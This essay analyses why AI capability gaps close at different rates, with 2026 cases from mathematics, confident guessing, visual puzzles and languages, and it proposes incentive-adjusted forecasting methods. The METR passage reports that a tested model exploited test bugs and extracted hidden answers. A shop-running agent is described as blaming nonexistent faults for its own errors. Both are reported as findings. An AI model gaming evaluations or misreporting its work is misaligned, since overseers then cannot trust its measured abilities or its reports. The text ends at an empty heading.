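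The surveyed experts also expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous mathematical problem. Instead, AI's manual skills have lagged far behind its mathematics, as Erdil predicted from an evolutionary rule a year after the survey. A forecast based on commercial demand would also have got the order wrong, since builders pay for wiring in every new house and almost nobody pays for proofs.

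## Four cases that separate demand from difficulty

The views on capability gaps predict different things in four cases: research mathematics, confident guessing, simple questions about pictures, and the quality of AI in different languages.

### Research mathematics

A company that sold only proofs would have few customers. OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is more practical than most pure mathematics, because engineers use the equations to describe moving fluids. But Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any applications may be years away, if they ever come. Mathematicians don't bring in much money as users either. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers free ChatGPT access to up to 200,000 researchers. The offer may win paying customers later, but it suggests that the company doesn't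 depend on this market now.

Others shared the surveyed researchers' expectation that the famous problems would not be solved soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

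AI advanced very quickly in mathematics, even though low revenue and great difficulty should both have made the field a late success. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI published advances on ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. It describes a spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

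### Why laboratories worked on proofs

OpenAI (2026) called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" when it announced the Erdős result. The problems are precise, people can check the answers, and a long argument works only if every part holds together. The company expected the same skills to help in biology and engineering, and eventually in automated AI research.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gives similar reasons in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. One mistake can invalidate a proof that took years, so a model that writes long proofs has to find and repair its own errors. Bubeck hopes to extend that ability to other sciences. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says companies have recognised that general intelligence needs both machine learning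 and mathematical precision. Some mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google or start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math.

Rivalry also mattered. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on September 1, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had in fact solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A dispute over credit followed (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). By Buckmaster's account, summarised in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI offered him authorship of a paper on its result but would not include Alpöge, who worked for a competitor.

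The size of the effort makes prestige a believable motive. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once in the group that found the proof, and the Navier–Stokes work used roughly 130 billion output tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price that Erdil and colleagues used for training environments, that comes to

*130,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $1.95 million*

Work on all the problems together used 300 billion tokens, or $4.5 million at the same price. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize and that its goal was to report on its models' progress.

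A supporter of the payment view can count all of this as *V*, the value of success to the developer. A forecast based on commercial demand alone would have been wrong, but prestige and usefulness inside the laboratory were obvious in advance. They still can't explain the timing. The Clay Mathematics Institute named its seven prize problems in 2000, so a company that solved one in 2016 would have become just as famous.

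### Equal rewards, unequal results

Laboratories had tried and failed shortly before they succeeded. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had attempted other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Anthropic had a similar experience that summer when Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and couldn't, but found a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function. The fame on offer was no greater in November, but some mixture of the model, the computing power and the way Alpöge worked with the model had changed.

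The Navier–Stokes case separates demand from difficulty less clearly, because incentive and capability both rose within days. A rumour raised the reward for trying, and OpenAI had a new model, in training since August 28, that was far better at mathematics than its predecessor. The rumour helps explain why the attempt started on September 1, but without the better model it might have ended like the attempts in August.

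The model behind OpenAI's October release of math manuscripts attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted. Hardly any of these problems had a paying customer, and a proof of any of them could have been checked, so neither demand nor verifiability can explain much of why the model made progress on some and not others. The most likely explanation is that the other problems were harder for this model, though they may not be harder for people.

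The solutions were also cheap to find. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Even if ten attempts failed for every one that worked, at the same cost per attempt, each solution would cost $2,200, which a modest amount of prestige would justify.

That price leaves out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI can spread over all its products. The company says the model behind the Erdős result was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. It had said the same of the model that scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown, quoted by Willison, contrasted that model with older systems for Go and poker, where researchers spent years getting a system to master a single game.

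This is good evidence for the general-progress view, but a "general-purpose" model can still have had practice in mathematics. Mathematics problems were among the first training tasks that laboratories bought, so research proofs may be close to skills that developers had deliberately trained.

### Cheap proof checking

The verifiability view predicts fast progress in mathematics, and the cost of checking fell dramatically in 2026. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how long people would need to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper into Lean. His figures imply about 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as much for a page of research:

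*166 pages × 20 × 40 hours = 132,800 hours*

GPT-6 Astra did the job in 17 hours. Checking by computer is even more important for the Riemann hypothesis, because no referee could read the proof, which would fill more than 250,000 pages according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

But easy checking is partly a result of AI progress, as well as a cause of it. Lean existed for years before models could write it fluently. Anthropic has since used AI to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and expects such work to save mathematicians some of the years they can spend evaluating a new result.

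Whether a proof helps anyone understand mathematics is still hard to score. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Thomas Bloom, who wrote about the Erdős result with other mathematicians, asked whether it had taught them anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The verifiability view predicts that AI will keep producing proofs faster than it produces explanations that mathematicians value.

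Mathematics supports the verifiability view more than the other three. Difficulty still explains which problems were solved first, but a forecaster who judged difficulty by how long people had been stuck would have been badly wrong. People disagree about whether to expect similar success in other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models may keep struggling to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding is also very hard to test.

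### Confident guessing

Almost every customer wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Results for four leading models in the autumn of 2026 varied widely.

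| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two steps why models guess. First, pretraining produces some errors because many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. The paper argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

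Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. Guessing on all 40 would add, on average, 10 correct answers and 30 mistakes.

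| Scoring rule | Expected marks if it declines 40 questions | Expected marks if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a mistake | 60 | 70 |
| A mistake costs 1 mark | 60 | 40 |
| A mistake costs 3 marks | 60 | −20 |

Under the first rule the guesser wins by ten marks, although three out of four of its guesses are false. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and setting the penalty for a mistake at

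*t ÷ (1 − t)*

With *t* at 75%, the penalty is 3 marks, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0, the same as declining. A less certain answer loses marks on average. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence if the others all kept rewarding guesses.

OpenAI's article on the paper gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

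| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by correct answers, though it made almost three times as many mistakes as the newer model. Subtracting one mark for each mistake would give o4-mini a score of −51 and the newer model −4.

The argument resembles the history of pollution control, in which inventors improved only what the rules rewarded, but it can't be the whole explanation. All four models in the autumn results faced much the same public benchmarks, yet one guessed about 15 times as often as another. Their developers must have made different choices in training, or some models must be better at identifying questions they can't answer correctly.

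The spread counts against the simple version of the difficulty view in which no known method can stop a capable model from guessing, because Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. But a model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. The hard part is to decline only the questions that the model would get wrong, and the rate doesn't measure how many correct answers a cautious model withholds.

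Customer demand may also be mixed. A refusal disappoints at once, while a false answer looks like a true one until somebody checks it. Someone who asks a coding agent to find a bug may prefer a guess, since a test will soon expose a bad one, but a lawyer would rather have no citation than a false one. A company that sells mostly to programmers could reasonably choose a different balance between guessing and refusing from one that runs a search engine.

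Guessing therefore supports the incentives view if "incentives" means the rewards developers actually respond to, and counts against it if the word means what customers say they want. AA-Omniscience can test this because its main index subtracts a point for each wrong answer. If labs start competing on that index and their models guess less without losing many correct answers, the reward was the obstacle. If guessing falls only because models refuse more questions they used to answer correctly, the problem is hard.

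### Clocks, grids and crossing lines

Few people would pay for software that counts how often two lines cross. Toner used this task in her talk on jaggedness to illustrate how strange AI's failures can be. The best models of 2024 correctly answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice.

The task comes from *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Each picture contained a red line and a blue line that crossed zero, one or two times, so random answers would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o scored about 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75%. The researchers also found that the part of each model that turns a picture into numbers captured enough information to solve the tasks, but the language model failed to use it. This suggests that better training could fix the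 problem without a new way of processing images.

Later results for other visual tasks show large gains. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for coloured grids, measured on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles.

| Task | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clock faces (ClockBench) | 13.3%, best model in September 2025 | 66.7%, best model a year later | 90.7% |
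| Finding the rule in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 41%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75%, Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% |
| Everyday pictures and videos (*Humanity's Sixth Sense*) | 31.2%, GPT-6 Sol | 46.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% |

Morris and colleagues report how far each model is from the human average in standard deviations, a measure of how much human scores vary. On the grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.02 standard deviations below the average and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.47 above it. In a mathematics contest, the same two models were 1.99 and 2.29 above the average. The gain was therefore much larger on the visual task, at 1.49 standard deviations compared with 0.30 in mathematics. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 of the contest's 15 points, so the mathematics gain could not have been much larger.

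Clocks and grids had public rankings, and ARC had prize money. Developers can also generate clock images for training by computer, but they can't easily generate large numbers of believable everyday scenes, such as people running after buses. The slower progress on everyday pictures fits this difference, but the comparison is rough because the tests cover different periods and models.

For *Have Multimodal Large Language Models Really Learned to Tell the Time on Analog Clocks?* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues, a small university team, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer-drawn clock faces. It became much better at reading similar clocks. When the researchers distorted the faces or changed the shape of the hands, it made large errors again, whereas a child who has learned to tell the time can read an unusual watch.

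So the quick gain took little effort, but nobody had made that effort. Reading clocks of any style is harder. A gap could therefore appear closed on a benchmark that contains only familiar designs when models have learned only those designs. ClockBench reduces this risk by using many different clock faces, and models still fall well short of people on it.

Demand for visual skill may also be higher than these puzzles suggest. Toner describes an experiment in which Gemini ran an online shop and blamed its troubles on a series of technical faults. Most of the faults didn't exist; Gemini was clicking in the wrong place. Companies would pay for agents that can use ordinary websites, and training them to do so could improve clock reading as a by-product.

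Models improved sharply at some tasks with almost no market once there was a score to compete for. This supports the incentive view more than the mathematics case does, if rankings and prizes count as incentives. Models' failure on distorted clocks supports the difficulty view, because the attention that raised the score didn't produce a general ability to read clocks.

### One task in many languages

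Speech recognition is the same task in Danish and Hausa, but the customers differ. Danish has about six million speakers, most of them well off, while Hausa has tens of millions in some of the poorest parts of West Africa. Speech recognition should improve first in Hausa if demand depends on how many people could use a product, but in Danish if it depends on how much they can spend.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022) compared the two in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They measured how well technology serves the world by giving each language a share of total demand:

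*share of demand = nᵗ ÷ (the sum of nᵗ over all languages)*

Here *n* is the number of speakers, and *t* sets how much that number matters. Every speaker counts equally when *t* is 1, and every language counts equally when *t* is 0. Suppose there are only two languages, with 90 million and 10 million speakers, and a translation program reaches 90% of perfect quality in the first and 10% in the second. The world score is 82% when *t* is 1 and 50% when *t* is 0. A developer can therefore serve most people well while neglecting most of the world's approximately 6,500 languages.

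The estimated wealth of a language's speakers also predicted the number of research papers about that language better than the number of speakers did. This is what we would expect if the payment view were right. Translation is as easy to score in one language as in another if someone supplies reference translations.

Rich countries have more customers, but they also have more universities, publishers and websites, so their languages usually have more text for training. Difficulty could explain the same pattern if models fail in Hausa because there is too little Hausa to learn from.

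In some languages, the amount of written text doesn't match the size of the market. Latin has almost no customers but two thousand years of writing, and chatbots handle it well. Swiss German has about five million prosperous speakers, but they mostly write in Standard German, and speech recognition for Swiss German has long lagged behind. Both examples suggest that text matters more than demand, but neither is conclusive, because Latin benefits from its similarity to Italian and Spanish, and Swiss German speakers can switch to Standard German when they use a machine.

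More recent work shows that the gap has narrowed for chatbots but not closed. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same questions in 29 languages, so the subject matter was equally hard in each. Scores still differed by up to 24.3 percentage points between languages with a lot of training text and those with little.

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) gives better evidence on data. It is a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including 500 that no such system had covered before. Most of these languages have too few wealthy speakers to matter to an advertiser. Meta worked with local organisations and paid native speakers to make recordings in places that had almost none. It defined good performance as fewer than 10 wrong characters in every 100.

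| Recordings available for training | Languages that met the standard |
|---|---|
| At least 10 hours | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 36% |

The same company used the same method on all these languages, so the difference in results can't come from a decision to ignore the poorer ones. It more likely comes from the shortage of recordings. The 36% is still impressive, since a model could hardly learn a language from so little audio without help from related ones. The general-progress view relies on this kind of spillover.

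Google Research's *ATLAS* (2026) estimates what it costs to add languages, based on 774 training runs. To cover twice as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much data in total. Since twice as many languages share that data, each needs only 83% as much as before, because the languages help one another. Computing cost rises roughly with model size multiplied by data:

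*1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96*

Doubling the number of languages therefore about doubles the cost. The first 50 languages can reach most of the world's spending power, while the next 50 cost the same and bring in far less. A developer who looks only at revenue will stop adding languages at some point, even though nothing technical prevents adding more. For most of the remaining languages, the 83% doesn't exist in written form, so somebody would have to pay to produce it as well.

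Enough users can make a market worth serving even when their incomes are low. In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions in 12 languages spoken in India, written with 261 local experts. The company described India as ChatGPT's second-largest market. Companies now have a commercial reason to support a language with 50 million speakers in a country like that. Support for a language with 50,000 speakers still depends on governments, charities or companies seeking good publicity.

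Of the four cases, language technology best supports the payment view, but payment works mainly through data. Models do badly in a small language because they have little data to learn from, and the data is scarce partly because nobody expected to earn money by collecting it. A grant for recordings can supply that data without creating new customers. If a few hundred hours of paid recordings bring the language up to the standard of one with plenty of data, low demand was keeping the gap open. If the language still lags, its grammar or sound system may be difficult for current methods, and a larger market would not be enough.

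## What this means for methods of forecasting AI

Most forecasts of AI extend a trend in benchmark scores or task length, collect experts' opinions, or reason from first principles about what a task requires. None of these methods includes a separate estimate of what developers will be rewarded for. That omission matters most for a capability gap that nobody is working on yet, because past progress on it is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody tried to close it.

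### Extrapolating benchmark scores

The simplest method is to plot the best score on a benchmark over time and extend the line. This can work while developers keep trying to raise that score. It is much less reliable for predicting performance on tasks outside the benchmark.

Developers can compare benchmark scores after every change to a model, so they soon start training for the benchmark. The score then rises faster than the broader skill behind it. Critics of extrapolation add that benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that somebody can score. They argue that training on many such tasks may make a model better at anything with those features, including benchmarks that no developer has trained for, but help less with work that lacks them. A model could beat specialists on graduate-level science questions and still need constant supervision as a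 research assistant.

Building more benchmarks doesn't remove this bias, because once a gap can be measured well, it becomes a training target too. Developers get the least feedback on the gaps that remain unmeasured, so a forecaster should expect slower progress there, and benchmark scores can't show how much slower.

Some evidence fits this argument. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits.

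Even if the argument is correct, unmeasured skills could still improve. Developers may also have good reason to start with what they can measure, because better coding agents let their researchers test more ideas, and some of those ideas may help with skills that are harder to score.

### Testing AI on real work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) proposes giving up some rigour in testing AI to get closer to real work. It uses GDPval to show why. The full test has 1,320 tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. At $75 an hour, the human work alone costs about $700,000. Models matched the experts soon after the test's release, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small.

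Alternatively, people can choose three tasks they regularly do at work, spend a short time getting AI to attempt each, and forecast when they would be willing to use the result. The newsletter's writer tried this in February 2026.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page that runs a complex economic model | Worked, but gave wrong predictions and lacked features | 10% | Late 2027 |
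| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but so flawed that the writer would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The writer found the article easier than the web page but expected AI to master the article about a year later, partly because of incentives. The United States has around 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. The total wage bill is therefore roughly $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, a ratio of nine to one, and writing is also harder to score.

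This is already an informal incentive-adjusted forecast. Nobody was training models on these three tasks, and the judge would have used the work, which are both advantages. But the writer calls the article's method "vibes-based forecasting", and someone with different standards could give very different dates. The results also can't be added up to predict when a job will disappear, since the worker moves on to whatever AI still can't do. When Hong tested newer models on Epoch AI's regular work that autumn, none met the standard for an employee, which is consistent with the writer's caution about 2026.

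### Trends in task length

METR's time horizon is probably the most closely watched trend in AI. It gives the length of task at which a model is likely to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

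*chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ]*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours. With *k* at about 0.8, the formula gives it an 80% chance on a task of 3.1 hours, which matches METR's figure. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five should therefore give it tasks of about three hours rather than 17.

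Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these and other values from METR's data file.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

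Even people who know the trend well have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, or one working week. Within two months her forecast looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task-completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

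Cheating can distort the figures much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden answers. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. The older set of tasks also had too few long tasks for the best models, since only 5 of its 228 took a person 16 hours or longer.

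Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed those 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first increase would have expected the second too soon.

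### What the task-length trend leaves out

The tasks behind the established trend come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Laboratories also have strong reasons to improve their models in these fields. Steady effort alone could produce an exponential trend. If developers halve the rate of fatal mistakes with every release, the time a model can work before making one about doubles with each release. The trend would then speed up or slow down if developers changed how hard they worked on the problem, and forecasters couldn't predict that change from the trend's past shape.

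Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. Epoch AI's newsletter cites METR's finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A hundredfold difference would turn a five-hour horizon into three minutes. If both horizons double twice a year, the time that screen work needs to catch up with today's software horizon is

*log₂(40) ÷ 2 = 2.7 years, or log₂(100) ÷ 2 = 3.3 years*

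METR has found similar growth rates in several fields, which supports the general-progress view and makes this calculation reasonable. But somebody had to build a test in each of those fields, so they don't represent neglected tasks. For work that nobody measures or pays to automate, forecasters know neither the starting point nor the growth rate.

The November update partly filled this gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. So judgement is improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such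 tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Expert judgement and first principles

Experts can forecast when AI will be able to do a task that has no benchmark. But AI Impacts told the experts it surveyed to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do it, so a forecaster who wants an arrival date has to estimate that choice separately. Experts also tend to reason from current methods. Epoch AI's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and image generation, which were all central to AI by 2025.

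Reasoning from first principles avoids some of this dependence on the present. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, combined it with the falling price of computing, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and predicted that human-level AI was a century or more away. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works better for tasks AI can already do a little, and that reasoning from first principles works better for tasks it can't do at all.

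Both approaches leave out who will pay. Erdil's rule about evolution and data could rank two office tasks as equally easy even if a million people did one and only 50 did the other, so it gives no reason to expect the first to be automated sooner.

### Building incentives into a forecast

A forecaster can combine these methods with an estimate of incentives. It helps to choose the gaps without relying on famous failures, for example by drawing tasks at random from a database of occupations. For each task, the forecaster records what would count as closing the gap, then estimates the yearly wage bill and the value of any other incentives.

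The forecaster can next look for evidence that somebody is spending money to close the gap, such as orders for training environments, job advertisements for specialists and company takeovers. If there is none, the forecaster can use the ratio of spending to wages on similar tasks.

People who have neither made nor seen the value and spending estimates should rate the difficulty. Otherwise the raters may take a large budget as a sign that the task is nearly solved, and the forecast would then count the same evidence twice. The raters estimate the chance that one serious attempt would succeed if a grader could score it perfectly, then lower that chance to allow for the graders available.

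The yearly chance that the gap closes is then

*1 − (1 − g) × (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *g* is the chance that general progress closes the gap without any work aimed at it, *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *n* is the number of independent attempts. The forecaster can estimate *g* by checking how often new models have closed gaps that nobody seemed to be working on. The number of attempts depends on yearly spending *S* and the cost of an attempt *C*:

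*n = (S ÷ C)^ε*

If *ε* is 1, four times as much money buys four independent attempts instead of one. If it is 0.5, the same money buys only two, because companies copy one another and make the same mistakes. Both values are within the range economists have found for drugs.

Here are two gaps with invented numbers. In both cases, the forecaster assumes that developers spend half a per cent of the wage bill.

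| | Filling in customs forms | Negotiating supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wages | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| Yearly spending by developers, *S* | $15 million | $200 million |
| Cost of one attempt, *C* | $15 million | $200 million |
| Chance of success with a perfect grader | 25% | 2% |
| Chance of success with a real grader, *p* | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance that general progress is enough, *g* | 5% | 5% |
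| **Yearly chance of closing** | **24%** | **5.5%** |

For customs forms, the chance of a solution within a year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.8) = 24%, or 42% within two years if nothing changes. Contract negotiation is worth 13 times as much in wages but is far less likely to be solved, because negotiators may not know for years whether they got a good deal.

Now suppose that spending on both quadruples.

| Gap | Current spending | Four times as much, *ε* = 0.5 | Four times as much, *ε* = 1 |
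|---|---|---|---|
| Customs forms | 24% | 39% | 61% |
| Contract negotiation | 5.5% | 5.9% | 6.9% |

An extra $45 million raises the chance for customs forms by at least 15 percentage points, while an extra $600 million hardly changes the chance for negotiation, nearly all of which comes from *g*. To improve the estimate for negotiation, a forecaster would learn more from studying how skills spread between tasks than from tracking budgets.

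The formula's input *p* will change as models improve, so a forecaster should get new ratings each year. If several well-funded attempts have failed since the last ratings, that is a reason to lower *p*, even if the reward has grown.

### Where the forecast could go wrong

A forecaster can easily revise their estimate of a task's value after seeing the result. Publishing the wage estimates and probabilities in advance prevents this, as long as nobody changes the standard for judging whether the gap has closed.

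Publicity causes a different problem, because a forecaster's list could change the outcomes it predicts. Developers may decide a failure is worth fixing once people start to laugh at it, as may have happened with clock reading. If a newspaper reported from the list that AI couldn't fill in a customs form, a developer might spend $15 million to prove it wrong.

Budgets are often secret. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders should therefore use a range for spending. If a forecaster thinks that one and four independent attempts at the customs task are equally likely, the chance of closing the gap is the average of 24% and 61%, or about 43%.

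Sudden spillover is probably the hardest problem. One measure of AI ability is the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Forecasters who used data up to April 2026 expected this length to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model at 15 to 40 minutes, and even the bottom of its wider range is 8 minutes. A jump like this could close many gaps at once, including some with no budget.

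Forecasts are also harder to score when one new model can close many gaps at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 neglected gaps a 5% chance of closing. If the gaps are independent, about five should close, and a result of 50 would show that the forecast was badly wrong. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model closes 50 of them, and otherwise none close. Each gap may still have a 5% chance, and the average is still five, but the result will be either 0 or 50. One period with one surprising model therefore can't tell us much about the forecast.

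### A test that could start now

Researchers could register a test in December 2026 and score it two years later. They would draw tasks at random from O\*NET and keep 200 that people can do on a computer and that competent workers do better than the best public models. Skilled workers would set the passing standard and write two sets of examples, one to use at the start and one to keep secret until the end.

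The organisers would then divide the tasks into two groups by lottery. They would publish 100 of them with examples, a public ranking and a prize of $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million, the same as the prize money for ARC-AGI-3. They would keep the other 100 secret and publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the task file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They would also need to test models through services that keep no record of the questions, which METR already requires for its private tasks.

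Because the lottery decides which tasks get attention, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and a powerful new model should help both. If more of the published gaps close, the reward is the likely cause. If about 30% of all the gaps close and each group has 100 tasks, luck alone would typically make the results differ by six or seven percentage points, so a difference of 20 points would be strong evidence and a difference of 5 would be weak. The locked examples would show whether a developer had taught its model the task or only the published version.

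Before the lottery, forecasters would also register several sets of probabilities for the 200 tasks. One set would give every task the same chance, as a simple version of the general-progress view suggests. Others would use only wages, only difficulty ratings or only ratings of how easy the task is to check, and the last would use the full formula. After the lottery, the organisers would compare the sets' Brier scores on the secret tasks, where the test had not created an incentive. If a quarter of those gaps closed, giving every task a 25% chance would score 0.19, so a method with a higher (worse) score would not be useful for choosing between tasks. If the full formula did no better than difficulty ratings alone, estimating incentives would not have been worth the effort.

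The two parts test incentives of different sizes. A prize of $20,000 and a place in a ranking might attract a university team, but they are tiny compared with a wage bill of several billion dollars. If the lottery made no difference while wages still predicted which secret gaps closed, the likely explanation would be that large markets affect which gaps close but small rewards have little effect.

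## Safety-relevant capabilities that nobody is paid to build

Hardly anyone earns a living from some of the abilities that could make AI safer, such as checking whether countries keep to treaties or working out what an AI system ought to value. A forecast based on wages would therefore rank these gaps among the last to close. If that forecast is right, they could stay open long after other capabilities have made AI dangerous.

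### Who would pay for a safer model

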